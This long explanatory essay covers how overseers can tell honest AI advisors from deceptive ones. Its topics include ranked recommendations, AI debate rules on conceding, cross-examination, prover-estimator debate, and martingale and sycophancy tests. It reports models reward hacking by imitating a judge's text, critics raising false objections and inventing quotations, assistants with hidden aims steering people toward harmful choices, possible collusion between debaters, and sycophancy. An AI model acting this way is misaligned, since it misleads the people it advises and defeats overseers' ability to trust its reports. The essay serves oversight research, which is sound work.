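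A list can also make honest advice more persuasive. Suppose a site is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, and keeping the money is worth 6.5. The council would refuse a single site, which is worth 6 on average. If the engineer compares two such sites and recommends the better one, its average value is 7, and the council should accept. Che and colleagues show more generally that an advisor in their model never gains by hiding a project. That result assumes the advisor ranks the projects as the client does, so it doesn't apply to a deceiver, who ranks them differently.

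The council would get a more honest ranking if it promised in advance how it would respond. In the wall and dredging example, it could commit to accepting a recommendation of the wall every time and a recommendation of dredging slightly more than a quarter of the time. The engineer would then do best by always naming the better project, and the council's average result would be about 6.1. The council would have to keep this promise even though an honest recommendation of dredging is worth only 5. But if the engineer secretly wanted to sell land, a promise to accept recommendations would serve that aim.

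A list written early also leaves out whatever people learn later. If the clay turns out to run under the river, the objection to the east wall applies to the west wall too, and an honest engineer ought to change the order. The council therefore can't treat every change as suspicious, which leaves a deceiver some room to change the order as well. The council could ask the engineer to write down at the start what would change the ranking, for example "if the soil is soft, the basin comes first". But a written ranking also gives the engineer a position to defend, which in Li's model can discourage advisors from correcting themselves. Comparing five options properly also takes much longer than studying one, so the lower half of the list may be guesswork.

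The ranking may be biased. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) cites an allegation that Apple changed its App Store rankings so that a search for music apps put Apple Music first and Spotify 23rd. An engineer can bias a ranking less noticeably by padding the list with hopeless options, or by putting an extravagant plan first to make the second look modest.

Bias can enter even earlier, when the advisor asks what the client wants. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks about the feature on which a sponsored product does best. The customer answers truthfully but isn't asked about a feature that matters more to them. A recommender that doesn't know about the sponsorship can then follow the evidence and still pick the wrong product. Similarly, if the east wall is the fastest option, an engineer who asks the council only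 how quickly it needs protection could rank the options accurately by speed and still get the land sold.

### Experiments with AI advisors

No published experiment seems to have tested whether ranked fallbacks help distinguish honest AI advisors from deceptive ones. Testing this would require measuring how often each kind of advisor names a fallback that serves the hidden aim. The first row of the opening table is based on invented rates of 25% and 85%.

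The closest result comes from *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which tested language models that tended to recommend sponsored products. Adding a short request for a comparison to the user's message cut the average rate of sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% in ten open models, and from 53% to zero in two older OpenAI models. This suggests that asking for alternatives at the outset can undo some kinds of steering. But these models were following a simple commercial instruction, and the experiment measured which product they recommended, not whether they ranked the others honestly.

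Other studies measured different outcomes. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) measured people's accuracy and how much they relied on an AI assistant that gave the pros and cons of every option and highlighted two. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had people choose an e-book with an AI shopping assistant, which in some cases was instructed to persuade them, and asked whether they had noticed any bias.

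Seeing all the options doesn't necessarily protect people from an advisor that argues for one of them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 233 people faced hypothetical decisions with four options each, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and then rated them again. In decisions about emotional problems, 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option when the assistant had a hidden aim, compared with 13% when it was neutral. About 86% of participants found the assistant with the hidden aim helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral one.

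## Should an AI debate let the debaters concede?

An AI debate can let its debaters concede, but how much the judge can learn from a concession depends on the scoring. If conceding loses the debate, a debater trying to win won't concede. Researchers have proposed rules under which a debater can concede a point and still win, or lose less by conceding than by lying. These rules favour honesty only when true replies are harder to rebut than false ones. In one training experiment, a critic often conceded at first but learned to stop.

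### Why both debaters hold firm

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a system argue for different answers to a question, a person or a weaker AI system decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The judge only needs to follow the dispute down to a point small enough to check, and doesn't have to work out the answer. The proposal relies on the hope that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one, which would make starting with a true answer the best way to win.

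Suppose the council hires a second engineer to argue for the west bank while the first argues for the east, and pays only the one it believes. This game is zero-sum, because whatever one engineer gains the other loses. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an engineer who concedes gets −1 for certain. One who holds firm and wins with probability *w* can expect *w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1, which is better than −1 whenever *w* is above zero. The engineers also lose nothing by continuing, unlike jurors who argue until one yields, who lose time. So both engineers hold firm, including an honest one who has just noticed a mistake in their own case. Because honest and dishonest engineers are equally likely to hold firm, their firmness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for or against their honesty.

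The council is supposed to learn from the arguments instead. If the east bank engineer has no answer to the survey showing clay, that counts against the wall even if the engineer never concedes.

Some experiments forbid debaters to concede. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each AI debater must defend an assigned statement for three rounds and is "not allowed to concede or abandon" it. This guarantees the judge a real disagreement. But a debater that defends a false statement under this rule is only following instructions, so its firmness isn't evidence that it wants to deceive.

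### Ceding an objection and still winning

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe rules that let a debater lose a point without losing the debate. They worked on debate at OpenAI in late 2019, with people standing in for AI systems. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

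Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend not to understand them, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. The team therefore introduced a stricter format:

1. Each debater makes an argument consisting of a few short claims.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument.
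3. The debater facing an objection either cedes it, in which case it joins their own argument, or challenges it.
4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections and nothing else.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who is right in the final round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

Under these rules, the east bank engineer can concede that the wall would block a footpath and still defend a wall with the footpath diverted. If the engineer challenges the objection that the clay is too soft, the outcome of the debate may depend on that objection. The engineer therefore has a reason to concede minor points and contest only the ones that matter.

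A ceded objection is harder for the judge to interpret. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that it was probably valid, though the researchers were fairly sure this was wrong. A debater who wants to win will challenge an objection only if that gives a better chance of winning than ceding it. For example, an honest engineer who has a 90% chance of winning after ceding a mistaken objection, but only an 80% chance of winning an argument about it, will cede it. A dishonest engineer who has a 10% chance of winning after ceding a valid objection, but a 15% chance of talking the judge out of it, will challenge it.

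In this example, holding firm is evidence of a weak case, but conceding is not evidence that the objection was good. A judge who knew these probabilities could take them into account. But the probabilities depend on how the judge interprets a concession, and Barnes and colleagues did not solve that problem.

They also told the judge to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. The judge could then accept anything the two agreed on, since an honest debater would have disputed a falsehood. A concession by either debater is useful because it settles a point without further argument. If both debaters are dishonest, their agreement doesn't show that a claim is true.

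### Questioning separate copies

A dishonest debater can also retreat without appearing to concede anything. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine and claims that five of them are no larger than 10. Only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater gets five by counting three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10", counting 5 both times.

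If "between" includes 5, there are indeed two, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't include 5, there is only one. As long as nobody defines "between", the debater can choose whichever meaning avoids the latest objection. An engineer would be doing the same if they said a wall will stand "on firm ground", and meant the surface when asked about depth and the gravel far below when asked about the surface.

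Cross-examination is meant to stop this. One debater questions a copy of the other, taken from the moment the other made the claim. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient later. In the primes example, the copy says that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10. The honest debater then attacks the claim that there are two such primes. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

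Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater much, because the rules let the questioner ask the same question about ten times, each time to a fresh copy of the debater, and choose which answer to show the judge. If each copy has a 30% chance of giving the damaging answer, the chance that at least one of ten copies gives it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The dishonest debater must either settle on a meaning from the start, which exposes the flaw, or risk a contradiction.

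Cross-examination also helps in theory. In an idealised mathematical model of debate without it, a limited judge can settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a manageable amount of memory. Adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practice debates, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. They also worried that it could make training unstable, because each debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent's copy of the same model while agreeing with its own copies. Nobody can copy a human debater, so they designed substitutes for the copies. In one untested version, each debater has a partner who waits outside and later answers the same question from the debater's earlier notes. The council could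 similarly ask two engineers from the same firm, in separate rooms, what "firm ground" means.

### Paying debaters to stop

Even with these rules, a debater who is about to lose has nothing to gain by admitting it. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tried to change that by having the judge decide, after each reply, whether it seems to refute the one before. If it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes, or says something unconvincing, gets 0 for that turn.

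In Demski's example, someone who has found $100 asks two AI systems how to spend it. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. This convinces the judge, so the second gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that everyone at the office is too health-conscious for doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, so the first gains 1 and the second loses 2. The second then concedes. Each ends up with −1, and the second would have risked losing more by going on.

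The game is meant to make conceding better than lying. Suppose a debater could answer with a falsehood that the judge would believe at first. After the reply, the debate stops with probability *p*. If it continues, the other debater rebuts the falsehood with probability *r*. Ignoring any later replies, lying is worth

1 − 2(1 − *p*)*r*,

while conceding is worth 0. Lying therefore pays only when 1 is greater than 2(1 − *p*)*r*. If the debate has a 10% chance of stopping and the lie a 90% chance of meeting a rebuttal, lying is worth 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.62, so the debater should concede. If the chance of a rebuttal is only 50%, lying is worth 0.10 and the debater should lie.

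If the penalty were only 1, lying would be worth 1 − (1 − *p*)*r*. This is positive unless *p* is 0 and *r* is 1, so a debater would lie whenever there was any chance of having the last word or of escaping a rebuttal. Demski concluded that the penalty had to exceed the reward, which means the game can't be zero-sum.

But the rule penalises any reply that is convincingly rebutted, even if the reply is true. The next table uses the same formula with other penalties and a 10% chance of stopping. It assumes that lies are convincingly rebutted 60% of the time and true replies 30%.

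| Penalty for being rebutted | Value of a lie | Value of a true reply | What a debater should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.73 | Reply whether or not the reply is true |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.46 | Reply only if the reply is true |
| 3 | −0.62 | 0.19 | Reply only if the reply is true |
| 5 | −1.70 | −0.35 | Never reply |

A penalty of 2 or 3 separates lies from truths here because of the assumed gap between 60% and 30%. If a skilled liar could rebut true replies as often as an honest debater could rebut false ones, no penalty would separate them. With a large enough penalty, the honest debater would keep quiet and the liar's first statement would go unchallenged.

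#### Sparing each other

In a post that Demski quotes, Vojtech Kovarik had already argued that debaters' interests should be completely opposed. Kovarik gives the example of a debater who spots a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chances but might confuse the judge.

Suppose the debater has an even chance of winning if they say nothing about the flaw. If they point it out, there is a 10% chance that the judge is too confused to reach a verdict, and if the judge does reach one, the debater has a 55% chance of winning. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, saying nothing is worth 0 on average. If a confused judge means a draw, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09. If both debaters lose instead, it is worth 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, so the debater does better to keep quiet about a fatal flaw.

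Demski answered that this example was about penalties for confusing the judge, which the proposed game doesn't have, but accepted that the broader worry applied. Each successful rebuttal gives the attacker 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent, so the debaters' combined score falls by 1. If both can fool the judge at will, their combined score is higher when they leave each other's claims alone. Demski compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by attacking but both lose if both attack. Demski thought that suitable training could prevent such a truce by rewarding each reply only for its immediate result. A debater trained this way would attack whenever doing so would gain points, without considering how the other might retaliate several turns later.

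#### Judging only at the end

Rohin Shah questioned whether the new scoring was needed. If some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal, and the debate is long enough to reach them, an honest debater eventually makes a point the other can't answer. A single verdict at the end then rewards honesty, even if the dishonest debater keeps arguing until the end.

Demski changed the scoring because a beaten debater might always find one more convincing falsehood, so that the result depended on who spoke last. Shah replied that no scoring system could help in this case. If every statement, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones. Honesty may still be an equilibrium, where neither debater gains by departing from it alone, but it is a weak one because lying can do just as well. Demski's penalties could even make things worse.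 The first debater could lie, and the second would concede rather than tell the truth and lose 2 points when the first rebutted it with another lie.

Demski eventually conceded. According to an edit, the post provides little argument for preferring scores that don't add up to zero, and in a late comment Demski wrote that the circumstances would have to be "pretty weird" for such scores to help. Shah gave up a separate claim in the same discussion, which was not scored.

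The remaining argument was that a debater in training might learn to be honest before it learned to lie well. Even if a convincing lie exists for every occasion, it may be harder to find than the truth. Demski thought it would be difficult to gain much confidence in this argument.

Demski's game may have another advantage, because it lets debaters concede instead of lying. If researchers could detect lying from a model's internal activity, they could penalise both debaters for it. In a game where the debaters have to give opposing answers and one must be wrong, that penalty would punish one of them for following the rules. Shah, however, expected that debaters who answered simultaneously could both be honest. Demski's game also has a drawback. Honest debaters concede as soon as they can, so their debates are short and give them little practice at rebutting lies.

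### Giving a probability instead of giving way

An honest debater can be sure an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. Under the cede-or-challenge rules, the honest debater in this position can only challenge a step at random or let the argument stand. The judge treats an argument as correct if nobody shows a flaw in it.

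A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument so long that nobody can find the bad step in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, designed a form of debate to deal with this problem. It gives the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that are supposed to support it.
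2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses the smaller claim on which it thinks the estimator's probability is most mistaken.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and the process continues until it reaches a claim simple enough to check.

A debater who estimates the probability of each claim doesn't have to find the bad step or choose between conceding and holding firm. If the east bank engineer gives 100 reasons why the wall will stand, and a second engineer knows that about one in ten is wrong but not which, the second engineer can give each reason a 90% chance of being true. The east bank engineer can show that many of them are true, but gains little because the second engineer already rated them as probably true.

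This works only if the scoring rewards accurate probabilities. One suitable method is the Brier score, where the penalty is the square of the difference between the estimator's probability and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 70% probability of being true. An estimator that says 70% receives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The average penalty would be 0.30 for accepting the claim completely and 0.70 for rejecting it completely. The estimator therefore does best to concede partially when the evidence is inconclusive.

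Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest debater can win with about as much computing effort as its opponent, provided the arguments are stable. An argument is stable if a small change in the probability of its supporting claims makes only a small difference to the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all be true is not stable. If each step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely (0.99¹⁰⁰). Small errors in estimating each step can therefore produce a large error in the conclusion.

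The guarantee also requires that the prover can break a true claim into checkable pieces within a manageable number of steps, and that the estimator plays its best response to the prover's strategy. A model in training may not come close to playing a best response.

#### A failed attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models on this kind of debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover claimed that a given answer was correct and broke the claim down, while the estimator gave its probabilities. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims several times and took a majority vote.

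Both roles started from a version of Meta's Llama with only 1 billion parameters, and training ran for up to 100 rounds. The researchers corrected the estimator after every round using the Brier score. They updated the prover every fifth round, rewarding it for finding claims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter models, the supporting claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%. An estimator that always assigns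 50% gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 on every claim and gives the judge no information.

Guan and Hou don't think this refutes prover-estimator debate. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way gradient-based training changes a model, which they call structural rather than a matter of scale. But they also list small models and shallow debates among the experiment's limitations. These models could hardly break a claim down or judge the pieces, so the experiment is weak evidence of how debaters that could do both would respond to the incentives. It also didn't include arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw, which the protocol was designed to handle.

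### When the assigned side is false

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting debaters' concessions, though its experiment had no opposing debater. Language models discussed questions on subjects such as physics and probability with people. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers told the model which one to argue for. Some models conceded to the person they were supposed to persuade. Models won people over 71% of the time when they didn't concede and 8% when they did.

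Models failed to argue their assigned side mostly when that side was a false answer. A concession from one of these models is therefore some evidence that its assigned answer was wrong. It is weaker evidence that the model is honest in general, because even a model willing to mislead people may concede when it can't construct a coherent case. The drop from 71% to 8% also shows how strongly a reward for persuasion would discourage concessions, although part of the drop may come from models conceding to people who already had good arguments.

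In a later experiment with GPT-5, the researchers left out the six questions on which models had conceded most. This made the debaters more persuasive but probably also removed questions on which the truth was easiest to defend. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when its answer was true and 63% when it was false, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

In the same experiment, people acting as persuaders first answered the questions themselves, so the researchers knew what each persuader believed. The persuaders' success in the final conversation depended on both whether the assigned answer was true and how they had first answered.

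| Assigned answer | Persuader had chosen it | Persuader had chosen the other one |
|---|---|---|
| True | 56% | 74% |
| False | 43% | 26% |

People who argued for a false answer did worse if they had known the right one (26% against 43%). That fits the hope behind debate that lying is harder than being sincerely wrong. But people who had got the question wrong were the most successful when told to argue for the truth, so believing a claim isn't what makes someone persuasive. Across true and false answers, persuaders did about equally well for and against their own first answer (50% and 48%). These figures come from only 123 final conversations, where the pattern was of borderline statistical significance, but it was clearer across all the conversations.

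### Training the critic not to concede

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes what happens to concessions when a model trains to win. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts serve as rewards for the model in training. That model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic would prevent this.

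In one experiment, a solver answered competition-style maths problems and a critic commented on each solution. Both roles used the same model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that said it was correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

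In most runs, the instructions called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm any solution it found correct. The critic often did so early in training but rarely did late in training. By then it had learned to point out skipped steps and quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. Another set of instructions told the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct, and the model ended up behaving the same way.

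The scoring gives the critic a reason to object even when the solution is correct. If the critic confirms the solution and all eight votes go to the solver, the critic scores zero. If it raises a false objection and wins one of the eight votes, it scores 0.125. Unlike in Demski's game, the critic loses nothing by raising a false objection, so it is worth doing even if the chance of confusing the judge is small.

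The critic's refusal to concede probably wasn't due to ignorance. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict instead, it improved only slowly. They suggest the judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent. An honest concession also has to convince the judge, and this judge's responses didn't make honesty easy to learn.

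Debate nevertheless produced a better solver than training on the judge's verdicts alone. At its best, the solver trained with a critic answered 74.7% of new problems correctly, compared with 72.6% for the one trained only on verdicts and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers. The verdict-trained solver later got worse as it learned tricks such as inserting text made to look like the judge's, while the solver with a critic stayed near its best.

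This is why DeepMind's researchers can tolerate a critic that never concedes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and say that it may lie without breaking the protocol. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win, since systems that were already misaligned could work together to fool the judge.

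An unrestrained critic can ruin the training, however. When the critic had no length limit, it won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply helped that judge, but the solver's instructions told it to argue against the criticism as hard as it could, which ruled out accepting a good one.

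Concessions can also mislead. In another part of the experiment, the researchers told the critic to steer the judge to the wrong verdict. Early in training, it sometimes followed this instruction by agreeing with plainly flawed solutions. Kenton and colleagues also mention a similar experiment, on easier problems, in which the critic learned to fool the judge with baseless criticism. In the version that gave each side two turns, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct and then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

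### Verdicts that don't need a loser

Debaters might concede more readily if the judge could accept both sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes debates in which the judge gives each debater a separate verdict and a confidence level, so it can find both right or both wrong. In one debate about a programming problem, the judge decided with 70% confidence that both were wrong. Two debaters who reach the same correct answer don't have to invent a disagreement, and one can accept the other's point without automatically losing.

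In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also compared debate with a single advisor who argues for an answer unopposed. They report that debate gave better results in code, logic and maths once the judge was capable enough. All three pairs of models above that threshold benefited, including one with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debaters and Opus 4.5 as the judge. Kenton and colleagues, describing this work, add that the critic must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A council that understood nothing about soil might therefore gain little from hiring a second engineer to argue with the first.

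Earlier results were mixed. According to Kenton and colleagues, short debates between people in a 2022 study didn't significantly help judges answer difficult reading questions. In a 2023 study, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Later experiments with language models gave better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

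Allowing draws doesn't by itself make training work. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, and it worked no better than training the solver without a critic. A draw gives the critic some reward for accepting a correct solution, but it can also reward the critic for letting a wrong one pass, as Kovarik feared.

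## How could an overseer test whether an advisor concedes honestly?

An overseer could raise criticisms whose merit it already knows and watch how the advisor revises its claims. To judge the revisions, the overseer needs a standard for how an honest advisor would change its mind. Probability theory provides one, though many sincere people don't meet it.

### Why honest people should end up agreeing

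In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot "agree to disagree" under two conditions. The first is that they have common priors, meaning that they would believe the same things if they had the same information. The second is that each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Their opinions must then be equal, even if neither has heard the other's reasons.

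Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, give the example of two witnesses to a speeding car. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. John's opinion is evidence for Mary, because he must have had some reason for it, and she shouldn't favour her own glimpse just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, both of them should give her glimpse more weight. If they keep exchanging their revised opinions, they should end up agreeing.

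Cowen and Hanson suggest that most disagreements persist because people believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson tentatively call typical disagreements dishonest because people criticise this habit in others, and so break their own standards when it leads them to disagree. They accept that most people believe what they say, so an engineer who holds firm out of vanity when advising a council could be dishonest in their sense without lying.

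The theorem doesn't apply to people with different priors, and theorists disagree about which differences are reasonable. Different training isn't enough to justify different priors, because two engineers can tell each other what they learned from past jobs. Cowen and Hanson argue that few differences would remain if people traced their opinions back far enough, since nobody's genes contain views on most of the things people argue about. Genes might lead people to believe their own judgment is superior, but John has little reason to trust that belief if he would have believed the opposite had he been born as Mary. This is a good argument against assuming that one's own judgment is better, but it doesn't help two engineers who can't say where their instincts about clay came from.

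People might also lack the time or computing power to reach agreement. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson found that the time spent exchanging messages isn't an obstacle, contrary to his expectation. Two people with common priors can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with at most a probability δ of failing, by exchanging roughly 1/(δε²) short messages, however much each of them knows. For a gap of ten percentage points and a 10% risk of failure, that is about 1,000 messages. But the calculations can be enormous. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion in this example.

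*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect rationality and common priors with a weaker condition that pairs such as a doctor and a diagnostic model might meet. For example, across the many cases where one says 70% after the other has said 40%, the event must happen 70% of the time. Pairs that meet this condition usually agree in about as many rounds as perfectly rational pairs would, and their final predictions are more accurate than either one's first predictions. But showing that an advisor meets the condition takes a long record of known outcomes, and a town builds too few flood walls to provide one.

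The council's best reason to keep disagreeing with its engineer is that the engineer may be insincere. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the soil is firm. The council would adopt that figure if it knew the engineer was sincere, and would otherwise stay at 40%. If it sees a 10% chance that the engineer is insincere, it should settle on 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. As Cowen and Hanson point out, a small doubt justifies only a small gap. But if the council sees a 50% chance of insincerity, it should settle on 65%, a gap of 25 points. An overseer who doesn't know whether to trust an advisor can therefore reasonably keep disagreeing.

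Agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Suppose two people each see a different coin toss, and someone asks them how likely it is that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) uses an equivalent puzzle to show that people can agree on a highly inaccurate estimate.

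### Revisions that nobody can predict

Aumann's theorem describes the end of a conversation, when both people have stopped changing their minds. *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) proves a related result that holds at any point in the conversation. If two rational people have common priors, neither can publicly predict whether the other's future estimate will be higher or lower than their own current one.

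Aaronson gives an example in which Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice puts it at 90%. Alice should expect Bob to move to 90% on average, not just to 10% or 15% out of respect for her opinion. He may know things that leave him at 85% or 95%, but she can't predict which side of 90% he will end up on. In real conversations, however, if John says the car is six years old and Mary says three, she can usually predict that his next estimate will be above three.

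The council can't apply this result directly to its engineer, because that would require common priors and trust. But the same reasoning applies to one person's beliefs over time without requiring either, so an engineer who expects to be less sure tomorrow should already be less sure today.

Suppose the engineer is 70% sure the soil is firm and is waiting for the result of a new boring. The boring would show gravel 80% of the time in firm soil and 30% of the time in soft soil, and clay otherwise. The chance of gravel is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. Gravel would raise the engineer's confidence to 0.56 / 0.65 = 86%, and clay would lower it to 0.14 / 0.35 = 40%. The average of these two figures, weighted by the chance of each result, equals the engineer's original 70%.

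A sequence of estimates is called a martingale if the expected value of the next estimate, given those so far, equals the present one. An overseer can test an advisor for this by checking, across many questions, whether its present view predicts the direction of its next revision. If it does, the advisor isn't updating on evidence alone.

This test works only with evidence that nobody picked for what it would show, such as the next boring. If the council reveals a survey that it already knows shows clay, it can predict that the engineer will become less confident, even if the engineer is honest. An honest but overconfident engineer can also fail the test. If only 70% of the claims that an engineer rates at 90% are true, good evidence will lower those ratings on average, and the council could have predicted the drop.

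### Measuring revisions in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this test to language models. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each model's reasoning and rated how strongly it believed a claim at each step, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × prior belief + constant + error.

*M* is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means the model tends to become more confident in whatever it already favoured, which He and colleagues call entrenchment.

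The study tested six models from early 2025 or earlier on three subjects: forecasts of real events, opinions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept research papers. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions gave a positive score. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves six percentage points further upward at each step than one that starts at 20%. The average scores were 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference (an average of 0.072, against 0.075 without instructions). When two copies of a model debated forecasts, no score differed significantly from zero.

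In the study by He and colleagues, models with higher scores made worse forecasts. They should have made better ones if positive scores came from models starting out too cautious and rightly becoming surer as they thought.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found a bias in the score. If the rater happens to read a belief as too strong, the next reading will probably be lower, so the model seems to have backed down. For a perfectly rational reasoner, the score then comes out at

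−σ² / (*V* + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the rater's errors and *V* is the variance of the true beliefs. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the beliefs 0.2, the score is −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2. Akke and colleagues corrected this by calculating the score with the belief from one step earlier, whose reading error is unrelated to the later ones. For a simulated rational reasoner, the correction moved the score from −0.035 to 0.002, which was not significantly different from zero.

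They then had five recent models, including GPT-5.4, plan a series of chemistry and biology experiments. All five had negative scores even after the correction, because they overreacted to each new batch of results. The bias lowers scores, so it doesn't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, which showed up as positive scores. The difference more likely comes from the tasks, since He and colleagues studied models reasoning on their own, while these models received new data in every round. An advisor might therefore grow too sure of its plan when left alone but give it up too quickly when someone presents a new fact.

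Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, developed a measure of sycophancy that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They ask a model how probable a claim X is, and how probable a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing the evidence:

P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))].

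The researchers compared this figure with the probability the model stated when the prompt contained no opinion, when it contained a third party's opinion that X was true, and when it attributed the same opinion to the user. An unnamed user's opinion is no better evidence than a stranger's, so any extra shift towards the user's opinion is sycophancy.

One study tested small open models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on predicting how conversations would end and on moral and cultural judgments. If each model started at 50% when the opinion was a third party's, attributing it to the user instead would move Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 52% and the smallest Llama model to 76%. GPT-4o mini reacted mostly to the presence of an opinion, regardless of whose it was. If it started at 50% with no opinion in the prompt, it would move to 58% with a third party's opinion and 60% with the user's.

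The models' probabilities weren't very consistent with each other even without an opinion in the prompt. They typically differed from the figure given by Bayes' rule by 0.20 to 0.45. Adding the user's opinion increased this error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and happened to reduce it when the model had underreacted.

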